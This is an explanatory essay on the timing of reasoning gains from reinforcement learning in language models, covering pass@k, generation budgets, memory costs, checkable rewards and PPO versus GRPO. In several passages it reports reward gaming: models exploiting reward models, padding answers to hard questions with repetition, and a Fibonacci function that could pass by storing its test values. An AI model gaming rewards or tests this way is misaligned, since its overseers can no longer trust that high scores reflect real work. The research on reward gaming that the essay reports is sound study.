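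Coding is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one in coding too, as it had in mathematics. Guessing therefore weakens their evidence from AIME but does not fully explain it.

One can also dispute that solving a problem once in 1,024 tries shows ability, since those tries help only someone who can recognise the right answer. On AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced a right answer within 16 tries on 36.7% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 16.7%. For a user with no answer key, a model that succeeds on the first try has an ability the base model lacks, even if the base model could already have produced every step of the solution.

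### Evidence that training can expand ability

Some trained models keep their lead over the starting model however many attempts each gets. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on code. On recent competitive programming problems, the smaller model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. In two sets of these problems, it solved 30 and 23 that the starting model had failed on all 64 attempts. Wen and colleagues found that another trained coding model also kept its lead.

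But all these models began from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers. Their results show that reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves, but don't show that it did so for a raw base model in 2024. Yue and colleagues found no lasting gap for DeepCoder-14B, which had a similar starting point, so the training recipe seems to matter.

Length of training may matter too. ProRL, a 2025 study of unusually long training runs, reported new patterns of reasoning and suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL also reported that pass@k fell in some cases.

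Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that outcome rewards mostly sharpen existing abilities when answers are shorter than about 8,000 tokens, the training data is narrow and the reward is only 0 or 1. Under those conditions, a model can most easily earn more reward by repeating whatever has already succeeded. They think discovery begins when a model learns to chain skills it already has, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it.

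Making several attempts within one answer works best if the model is better at checking than at solving. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the model always recognises a correct solution. An answer containing five attempts then succeeds 67% of the time. Training rewards these longer chains because they succeed more often, even if the base model hardly ever writes them. If the attempts are independent, training only raises pass@1 to the base model's pass@5. Training adds ability if later attempts use what earlier ones revealed, so that the model reaches solutions that separate attempts would almost never find.

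Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with artificial word problems remains the clearest demonstration that reinforcement learning can add ability. Practice on problems slightly too hard for the model enabled it to solve still harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that researchers must train a model in stages to reach problems it never solves. The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to base models but lowered it after supervised fine-tuning.

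A model's overall score can also fall even when training has taught it to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some new ones but lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Limiting updates to problems on which all 8 rollouts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests, while updates on easier problems could lower it.

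### Why the answer varies between tasks

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported both outcomes from the same training in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on many kinds of task with up to 1,024 tries. The most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from about a third to about half. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

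The researchers also compared the methods the models used, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. Across 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model per question, the base model used an average of 3.24 methods per question and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one coding problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

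The base model may already have used those methods. A method that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that pass@k can rise or fall when training only changes how often a model picks its existing methods. It rises if training makes a rare method that a task needs more common, and falls if training makes that method rarer. So even a real rise in pass@1024 does not prove that training added a new method.

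### What follows for 2024

Whether a laboratory could have obtained the gain earlier matters more for the timing than whether the method was wholly new. Most of the improvement in the open experiments came from problems that base models already solved occasionally. Those gains required a good enough base model and fairly short training, so the lack of such a base model can explain why they were impossible in 2019, for example.

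They explain much less of the delay after 2022. Minerva's results on MATH show that models already had some ability that could be sharpened. Karan and Du's method would not have required a reward, although the number of tokens it uses would have been a burden at the time. If sharpening accounts for most of the gain on problems of that difficulty, laboratories could probably have had much of it two years earlier. This strengthens the case that the laboratories lacked know-how or interest.

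On AIME, however, sampling tricks did not reproduce the gains, and the trained models' reasoning improved as well as their scores. R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 450 in the longest run that Yue and colleagues reported. Yue and colleagues wanted to test R1-Zero, but their equipment generated only about 50 tokens a second, too slow for hundreds of long answers per problem. They did test Magistral-Medium, a model about as good as R1 that Mistral had trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its lead over the starting model shrank as k grew. In a later talk, they said their conclusion applied only to current open-source training, and listed larger models, more varied data and more computing power among the possible ways past the limit.

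The sharpening result may therefore come partly from short training runs that left few tokens for reasoning. Context windows in 2021 and 2022 were well under 8,000 tokens, so every attempt in those years fell within the range where Setlur and Kumar expect outcome rewards to do little more than sharpen what the model can already do.

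## Longer contexts and generation budgets

Setlur and Kumar's 8,000 tokens are about twice the context length of GPT-3.5 and four times that of GPT-3. Short answers may therefore have been the main obstacle before 2024. On this view, a model needs thousands of tokens to check a step, notice a mistake and start again. Earlier models either could not hold that many tokens or were too expensive to sample at that length, and the large gains came once both limits had eased. The evidence supports this explanation for the highest scores on hard problems, but models have also made large gains with fairly short answers.

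### Reading a long text and writing one

The generation budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write for one answer. The developer can set it as high as the space left in the context window after the question, but often sets it much lower. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *e3* that developers often train models on contexts of 128,000 tokens at the end of pre-training but allow outputs of only about 32,000 tokens in post-training, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

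A large context window is not enough for reinforcement learning on reasoning to succeed. The model also has to learn to write long answers that make progress on the problem, and supervised fine-tuning on short solutions teaches it to stop early. GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens, yet it wrote only 711 tokens on average on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Tülu 3 gained little from reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1, which had a window of the same size.

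### Raising the limit during training

DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 steps of training, then 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Accuracy and average answer length both jumped when the limit doubled, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to the new limit. R1-Zero also began to use "wait" much more often at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed to the behaviour that DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

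An answer that reaches the length limit usually gets no reward for correctness, however good its reasoning, because it stops before giving a result. A higher limit lets some of these answers finish, which can raise the score before the model has learned anything new. It also stops training from discouraging long attempts that were going well. DeepSeek did not report a run that kept the old limit, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

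The higher limit was probably not essential. In the first round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the limit stayed at 32,768 tokens, and the resulting model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%. This model had a head start because DeepSeek had first fine-tuned it on examples adapted from R1-Zero's answers. Even the lower limit was eight times the context window of GPT-3.5.

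Moonshot went further with Kimi k1.5, extending the context window in reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens, and found that performance kept improving as the window grew. It named long context and a better training algorithm as the two key ingredients. To save computation, it split very long rollouts across training steps, saving the unfinished text and continuing from there instead of generating it again. Scores and answer lengths rose together during training, which is consistent with longer answers improving the scores but does not show that they did.

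### Many short attempts or one long one

A model with a small window could also spread its tokens over many separate answers and take a vote. DeepSeek's comparison suggests that this is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. On the 366 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with a single answer. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Sixteen answers from GPT-4o total about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's average, but voting among them barely improved its score. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer.

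DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another. Voting also fails whenever a wrong answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

But R1 and GPT-4o differ in their base models and training as well as in the length of their answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a cleaner test that changes only the length, using s1-32B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of reasoning. Whenever the model is about to stop thinking, a program removes the end marker and adds "Wait", so that the model continues. Its scores rose as it thought for longer, and since its parameters stayed the same, the extra length must have caused the improvement. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the answers of a raw base model,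 which had not learned to use the extra length, the score fell.

### What a long answer costs in memory

A language model uses all the earlier tokens to choose each new one. For each earlier token, the software stores two lists of numbers per layer, called a key and a value, so it does not have to recompute them. The memory needed for an answer therefore grows in proportion to its length.

GPT-3 had 96 layers, and each list held 12,288 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

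2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

The table compares this with two designs that store less. The first is a hypothetical model with GPT-3's dimensions in which each group of eight attention heads (the units within a layer that look up earlier tokens) shares one set of keys and values. The second is DeepSeek-V3, which stores one compressed list of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers.

| Design | Per token | 1,000-token answer | 32,000-token answer |
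|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.7 MB | 4.7 GB | 151 GB |
| GPT-3 with shared keys and values | 0.59 MB | 0.59 GB | 19 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.07 MB | 0.07 GB | 2.2 GB |

The processors DeepSeek used for R1 have 80 GB of memory each. Ignoring the space the model itself takes up, one processor could hold 17 answers of 1,000 tokens from GPT-3, but not even one of 32,000 tokens. It could hold 35 answers of 32,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-3 had been able to handle that many tokens, a laboratory could have spread its longer answers over several processors, but this would have been very expensive.

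The first of these savings came in 2019, when Noam Shazeer of Google proposed that all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In May 2023 other Google researchers proposed sharing them within groups of heads, which loses less quality, and Meta used this in the largest Llama 2 model that July. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

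Other advances made better use of the same processors. FlashAttention, published by Stanford researchers in 2022, avoids storing the full grid of comparisons between tokens. That grid grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. Orca, a serving system from 2022, starts a new answer as soon as another finishes, so short answers do not have to wait for long ones. vLLM, released in June 2023, assigns memory in small blocks as each answer grows, whereas earlier systems often reserved enough for the longest possible answer. DeepSeek used vLLM to sample R1-Zero's rollouts, and also had the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them, which reduced the wait for the longest answers.

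Most of these dates fall between 2022 and mid-2024, which fits the explanation. But the basic idea of sharing keys and values was available in 2019, and OpenAI could already offer a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 in March 2023. Limited memory is therefore a good explanation for why nobody trained on very long answers in 2021, but a weak one for OpenAI after early 2023. Computing time may still have been a constraint, since every extra token takes more of it.

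### Longer answers without better reasoning

Length alone does not make a model more accurate. DeepSeek's small models filled their longer answers with repetition, and Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder tokens did not help Llama.

Yeo and colleagues trained two models that they had already fine-tuned on QwQ's long chains of thought, using a window of 16,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for correct answers. Both models wrote longer and longer answers until many exceeded the window, and accuracy fell. The researchers then tried a reward that penalized short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage more thinking on hard problems. This made training more stable, but with enough training the model began to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced the problem.

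Some growth in length comes from the way training software averages its updates. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens:

push on each token = A / (number of tokens in the rollout)

When a rollout's advantage is divided by its length, each token in a long rollout gets less weight. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00058 in one that is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 in one that is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and among right answers it favours the short ones. A model can thus learn to make its wrong answers longer, which raises its average length without any improvement in reasoning.

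Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where every text has the same length, so the division does no harm. They divided by a constant instead, and also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

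Liu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a corrected version on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. The corrected version prevented this extra growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with about the same accuracy. So some of the growth was useful and some was a side effect of the error in GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues did not repeat R1-Zero's training, so nobody knows how much of its growth was useful. The error was already in PPO software before DeepSeek published GRPO, so it doesn't explain well why long reasoning appeared only in 2024.

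### Training with short answers and testing with long ones

A laboratory that could not run long rollouts in training might have used short ones and allowed longer answers afterwards. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) proposes a way to train with short rollouts so that the model does better when given a larger budget than it had in training, which the paper calls extrapolation.

Ordinary training often doesn't teach models to improve when given a larger token budget. Setlur and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and found almost no improvement when they raised the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their own version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, kept improving up to 32,000.

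Setlur and colleagues traced the difference to whether a model can check answers better than it can find them. In Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, proposed solutions are easy to check. After training with a budget of at most about 1,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving at the game when given 8 to 16 times that budget. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model rarely checked its work, 16 times the budget added at most 2 points. They then fine-tuned the model on multiplications that included checks. Reinforcement learning now made its answers longer, and larger budgets helped again.

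More recent results show that training with a short token limit can hurt a model's performance when the limit is later raised. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, which already writes long reasoning, on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They then tested it on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The trained model beat the original by 34.8 points when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but scored 30.2 points lower when both could write 64,000. At the higher limit, the original used 27,320 tokens on average and the trained model only 4,970. Replacing the trained model's ending with "Wait", up to four times, did not raise its score. Models from Google and Nvidia showed the same pattern.

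Training probably pushed the model away from long reasoning because rollouts that reached the token limit without an answer received no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that performance at longer limits fell less after training on easier problems, where fewer rollouts reached the limit. After training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model trained on GSM8K scored 6.8 points below the original at 64,000 tokens, while the model trained on competition problems scored 22.3 points below it. But training on GSM8K also improved the score at 8,000 tokens by much less, 11.6 points compared with 41.3.

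A limit of 4,000 tokens would have done less harm in 2022, because models did not write long reasoning to begin with. But it would probably have kept a laboratory from discovering that its models could do much better by thinking for longer, since training would have rewarded only output that fit in the window.

But a larger context window does not always improve results. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples each time, and the 8,000-token version did best. They concluded that a model may need more training to use a larger window. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend raising the generation budget in stages, starting with the smallest one that lets the model finish most of its answers and still benefit from writing more.

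### Whether length was a cause or a result

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They grew because longer attempts succeeded more often, and perhaps partly because of the averaging error. The added length then led to further gains, since the model could now finish solutions that would not have fitted into a short answer.

This process depends on learning from failures. Setlur and colleagues removed the part of each update that pushes the model away from wrong answers, which left a method close to the one Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. The model's answers became less varied, and it did not learn to write as much or check its work as often. Making short failed attempts less likely makes longer attempts more likely, whereas a model that imitates right answers learns to stop where they stopped. Early methods that learned only from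 right answers would therefore have been slow to produce long reasoning, even with a large context window. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that the usual form of PPO also limits length, because it applies the penalty for drifting from the reference model at every token.

Large gains on hard problems do not always require a large context window. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, the same as Llama 2's, and Liu and colleagues trained it to score 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. Zeng and colleagues' figure of 24.0% is more reliable because it averages 32 answers per problem. Memorised problems may have raised both scores, but GPT-4o scored only 9.3% with a window about 30 times as large. A short window can explain why a model in 2022 would not have reached R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it does not explain why nobody reported a score between 20% and 30%.

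If limits on answer length had been the only obstacle, DeepSeek could have succeeded well before R1. In May 2024, four months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek-V2 already had a window of 128,000 tokens and could generate long answers efficiently, so neither the window nor the memory needed to fill it was holding the company back. DeepSeek-V2 was also one of the larger models on which DeepSeek's reinforcement learning eventually worked.

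## Tasks with answers a program can check

Between its first work with GRPO and R1, DeepSeek changed the reward as well as the model. When it introduced GRPO in February 2024, its researchers still scored mathematical solutions with trained reward models, including some that judged individual steps. For R1-Zero they compared final answers with known ones. This suggests another explanation of the timing:

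1. Large gains on hard problems need thousands of training steps.
2. A model trained for that long against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.
3. A program that checks final answers leaves far less to exploit.
4. Laboratories lacked suitable checkable problems until shortly before the gains appeared.

The evidence for the two middle premises is good. The last premise is much weaker, because researchers were already rewarding models for checked answers in 2022.

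### Reward models under long training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains against a reward model for too long. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained a language model against a small reward model and followed both scores. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

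score = d (α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. Without a penalty for drifting, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if the formula holds that far, training for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would eliminate the whole gain.

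Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not raise the peak "true" score, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. That score came from another network, so the experiment shows a growing disagreement between two reward models rather than between a reward model and people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

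DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a model against its reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising as the model got worse at Codeforces programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. That stage still raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Reward models were good enough for a few hundred steps of training, but R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps.

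### Comparing instead of judging

One problem in DeepSeek's training data asks for the only positive integer n for which the minimum of a certain sum of n square roots is a whole number. To solve it, the model has to show that the minimum is √(n⁴ + 289) and then find the n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The checker only has to compare the model's boxed answer with 12.

For code, Lambert gives the example of a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the function and tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55 for n = 0, 1 and 10. The model can write the function in any way, and the checker doesn't need a reference solution. But a function that only stored those three numbers would also pass, so a reliable checker needs many varied tests.

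Lambert contrasts these tasks with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation is accurate, clear and complete, but there is no single result to compare it with, so in training a reward model usually scores it.

Rewards computed by a program can go wrong too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which uses only such rewards, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

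### DeepSeek's questions

*DeepSeek-R1* lists four main sets of questions for training on reasoning.

| Subject | Questions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Competition coding | 17,000 | Results on hidden test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option, out of four to eight |
| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option or a number |

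DeepSeek also used 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, which came with unit tests. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

The science questions show that a checkable answer is not always informative. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 99% of its groups of 16 rollouts contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO would update the model on nearly all of these groups, although the right answers come from luck rather than knowledge of chemistry.

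Some of the checkers took work to build. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their test cases. It had its earlier model DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generated test inputs. The researchers threw out tests that correct submissions failed and kept sets of tests that caught incorrect submissions.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

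A process reward model scores every step, so it should catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Hunter Lightman and his colleagues at OpenAI published influential work on such models in 2023, before o1. DeepSeek tried them and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labelling may be too inaccurate, and people cannot label enough steps.
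- The language model ends up exploiting the process reward model, and retraining the latter costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

Only the risk of exploitation applies equally to reward models that score whole answers. DeepSeek added that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and that its own failure with them does not prove they cannot work in training.

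Step-by-step rewards have since done well where a program can assign them. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) describes geometry problems whose intermediate results a program can check. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for final answers got 79.1% of the intermediate results right, but got all of them right on only 5.9% of problems. Rewarding it for the share of intermediate results it got right raised that 5.9% to 15.2%. So DeepSeek's difficulty was probably more with learned judges and unclear steps than with rewarding steps at all.

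### Checkable problems before 2024

GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and APPS, a large set of coding problems with tests, all date from 2021. Programmers have used unit tests for far longer. The answers in the two mathematics sets were also easy to match because they were short. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 1 word for GSM8K and 1.3 words for MATH.

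Researchers used these answers in different ways. When OpenAI released GSM8K, it used the known answers to train a second network that ranked candidate solutions. Five months later, Zelikman and colleagues used known answers directly to decide which reasoning to train on.

*Tülu 3* (2024) is the clearest open precedent for DeepSeek's reward. Lambert's team kept the standard set-up for training on human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. They applied this method to mathematics and to instructions a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They presented it as a simplified form of earlier methods, including one by Zelikman and colleagues. The gains were small, which shows that replacing the reward model was not enough.

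Checkable answers can therefore explain why the large gains came first in mathematics and code, but not why they came in 2024. They explain at most part of the difference between DeepSeek's results in February 2024 and January 2025, because its base model and generation budget also changed in that time.

### Enough problems of the right difficulty

Perhaps laboratories had checkable problems but too few that were hard enough to be useful. Questions that are too easy waste GRPO's rollouts, as do questions that are too hard. At a pass rate of 95%, all the rollouts in a group of 16 are right 44% of the time, and at 99%, they are all right 85% of the time.

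Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model already scored 93.5% on GSM8K before this stage of training. If it had that pass rate on every question, about a third of such groups would be entirely right. It probably solved most questions almost every time, so even more groups would be entirely right and therefore wasted. Lambert's team used PPO, but a value model that correctly predicts success leaves just as little to learn. This may be one reason the score did not change.

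The right difficulty also changes during training. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest of MATH's five levels. On the hardest level it improved from about 55% to 90%. MATH alone would have become less and less useful for training such a model, but DeepSeek's own questions went up to international olympiad level.

DeepSeek took its mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023, so the problems existed by the end of 2022. A well-funded laboratory could have paid people to collect them and put the answers into a form a program could match. Large public sets of such problems came later. NuminaMath, with about 860,000 problems and solutions ranging from school exercises to olympiads, came out in July 2024. The lack of a large public set before then could explain why groups outside the leading laboratories succeeded only from 2024, but it doesn't explain the timing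 of OpenAI's results, which date from 2023.

Useful gains don't require a huge collection of problems either. Zeng and colleagues achieved them with 8,000 training problems. R1-Zero's run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats. A run of that length would go through MATH's 7,500 training problems about 44 times. Lambert says training can return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

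Turning ordinary questions into checkable ones is harder. Su and colleagues found that simple rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data, and 45.4% of the questions across many subjects. Yeo and colleagues started with 462,000 questions from web pages and kept the 115,000 that had short answers and that QwQ-32B-Preview could solve. With a rule-based checker, a model trained on the filtered questions scored 41.4% on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, compared with 35.1% for one trained on the unfiltered questions. QwQ came out in November 2024, after o1. Better models therefore made problems easier to prepare, which would have helped the groups that followed o1 more than OpenAI.

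### How accurate the checker has to be

No answer key is perfect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) sums up a checker's usefulness in one number:

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference between those rates, J, is 0.7, and a right answer still gets much more reward on average than a wrong one. As long as J is above zero, the checker's errors mostly slow learning. When J is zero or below, more training does not help and may make the model worse. Accepting wrong answers tends to be worse than rejecting right ones.

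This also shows why a reward model is more dangerous than a program with the same error rate. Suppose a reward model starts with those same figures, and the language model then learns a style of wrong answer that the reward model nearly always accepts. As the language model uses that style more often, the share of wrong answers accepted could pass 90%, and J would turn negative.

Experiments have given different results on how much reward errors harm training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple programming problems and corrupted some of the rewards. With up to 20% noise, the model scored within 1 point of its result with clean rewards, and with 30% noise within about 2 points, although the margins of error allow for larger losses.

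Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that incorrect answers did more harm. At least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers that had appeared to work almost as well as correct ones in the University of Washington's experiments with Qwen were right. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers. That score was about the same as when any answer in a box earned the reward. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the model scored 1.5 points lower.

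Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of error each study used. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors during training, so the errors partly cancelled out, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time the question returns. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers had also been produced by the base model, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

They also tested the effect of human errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries. Across five models, training on the corrected version gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. That is a substantial difference, but an answer key would have to be very bad to prevent large gains altogether. Errors in GSM8K or MATH probably did not hold the field back for three years.

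### Rewards for answers a program cannot check

Checkable answers were less essential than DeepSeek's experience suggests if learned judges can now support long training. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on college exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics. They used either a rule-based reward or a 7-billion-parameter judge that read the end of each answer and decided whether it matched an expert's. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule-based reward and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge.

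The program was the worse reward here because it could not recognise a correct answer in different words. But the judge had an expert's answer to compare with, which is much easier than assessing an explanation of opportunity cost without one. Su and colleagues also scored the final test with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model they had used to train their judge. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which answers that family of judges accepts.

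DeepSeek likewise found that a language model can safely compare short answers with a known one, but that this works less well for long or open-ended writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and kept reinforcement learning short. It left proofs out of R1's training, but for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained a model to grade proofs, used the grades as rewards, and kept improving the grader as the proofs got better.

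These successes show that long training does not always need a program to check the answers. They are weaker evidence about the years before 2024, because the new judges depend on better language models. A laboratory in 2022 had no judge of that quality, so a program was probably the only source of reward it could have trusted for thousands of steps. It already had problems whose answers a program could check.

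## Simpler and more stable algorithms

A laboratory with a good base model and reliable rewards still needs an algorithm that keeps working for thousands of steps. Before 2024 researchers had two famous examples to copy. PPO was the usual algorithm for training on human feedback, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Neither transferred easily to long reasoning, which suggests another explanation of the timing:

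1. PPO and AlphaGo's kind of search both rely on a network that judges unfinished work.
2. On long chains of thought, this network is expensive and often wrong, so training is slow or collapses.
3. Laboratories depended on such methods until 2024.
4. GRPO and similar algorithms do without the network, so training could finally scale.

Experiments confirm that the network causes trouble. They also show that PPO works about as well as GRPO once researchers change one setting.

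### Judging half an answer

PPO uses a value model, a network that predicts the final reward from the question and the answer so far. Changes in this prediction determine how much credit each part of the answer gets. If the predicted chance of success is 30% before a step and 80% after it, the step gets an advantage of about +0.5. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in principle PPO should learn more from each rollout.

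In practice the prediction is hard. The only reward comes at the end, and the value model has to use it to learn how promising each earlier point was. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model with a long chain of thought often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. If the language model makes an algebra mistake halfway through, the value model has to recognize the mistake and also estimate how likely the language model is to correct it, perhaps 5,000 tokens later.

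*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested PPO's value models on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps in a solution. It replaced them with direct sampling, in which the language model finishes the solution several times from each step and the share of right answers serves as the value estimate. This method beat both PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, and reached their best scores in as little as a third of the time. Knowing which steps helped is therefore useful, but PPO's value models supplied little of that knowledge, which may be why GRPO loses little by omitting them.

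### What GRPO removes

A value model is usually about as large as the language model. Training a network commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need about 10.7 terabytes, the combined memory of about 134 of the 80-gigabyte processors that DeepSeek used. Training a value model of the same size as well would double the memory needed.

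GRPO also keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model separate from the reward. PPO normally subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, which favors shorter answers. If the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1, while one of 10,000 tokens loses 1.0, the whole reward for being right. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy, against which drift is measured, with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point over a long run.

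### One setting in PPO

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its lambda parameter was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO. With lambda at 1.0, PPO came close to GRPO.

Lambda controls how far PPO trusts the final reward and how far it trusts the value model's predictions along the way. At 1.0, a token's advantage is simply the final reward minus the prediction at that point. At lower values, the final reward fades by a factor of lambda with every token that separates it from the token in question:

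share of the final reward that arrives = λ^(number of tokens to the end)

When λ in generalized advantage estimation is 0.95, a token 100 places before the end of a response receives 0.6% of the final reward, and a token 1,000 places before the end receives practically none. The training signal for early tokens then depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

The default lambda came from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and a lower lambda reduces noise. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) showed that it works badly for long reasoning. When a model already fine-tuned on long chains of thought was trained with PPO's usual settings, its answers quickly became shorter and its AIME score fell.

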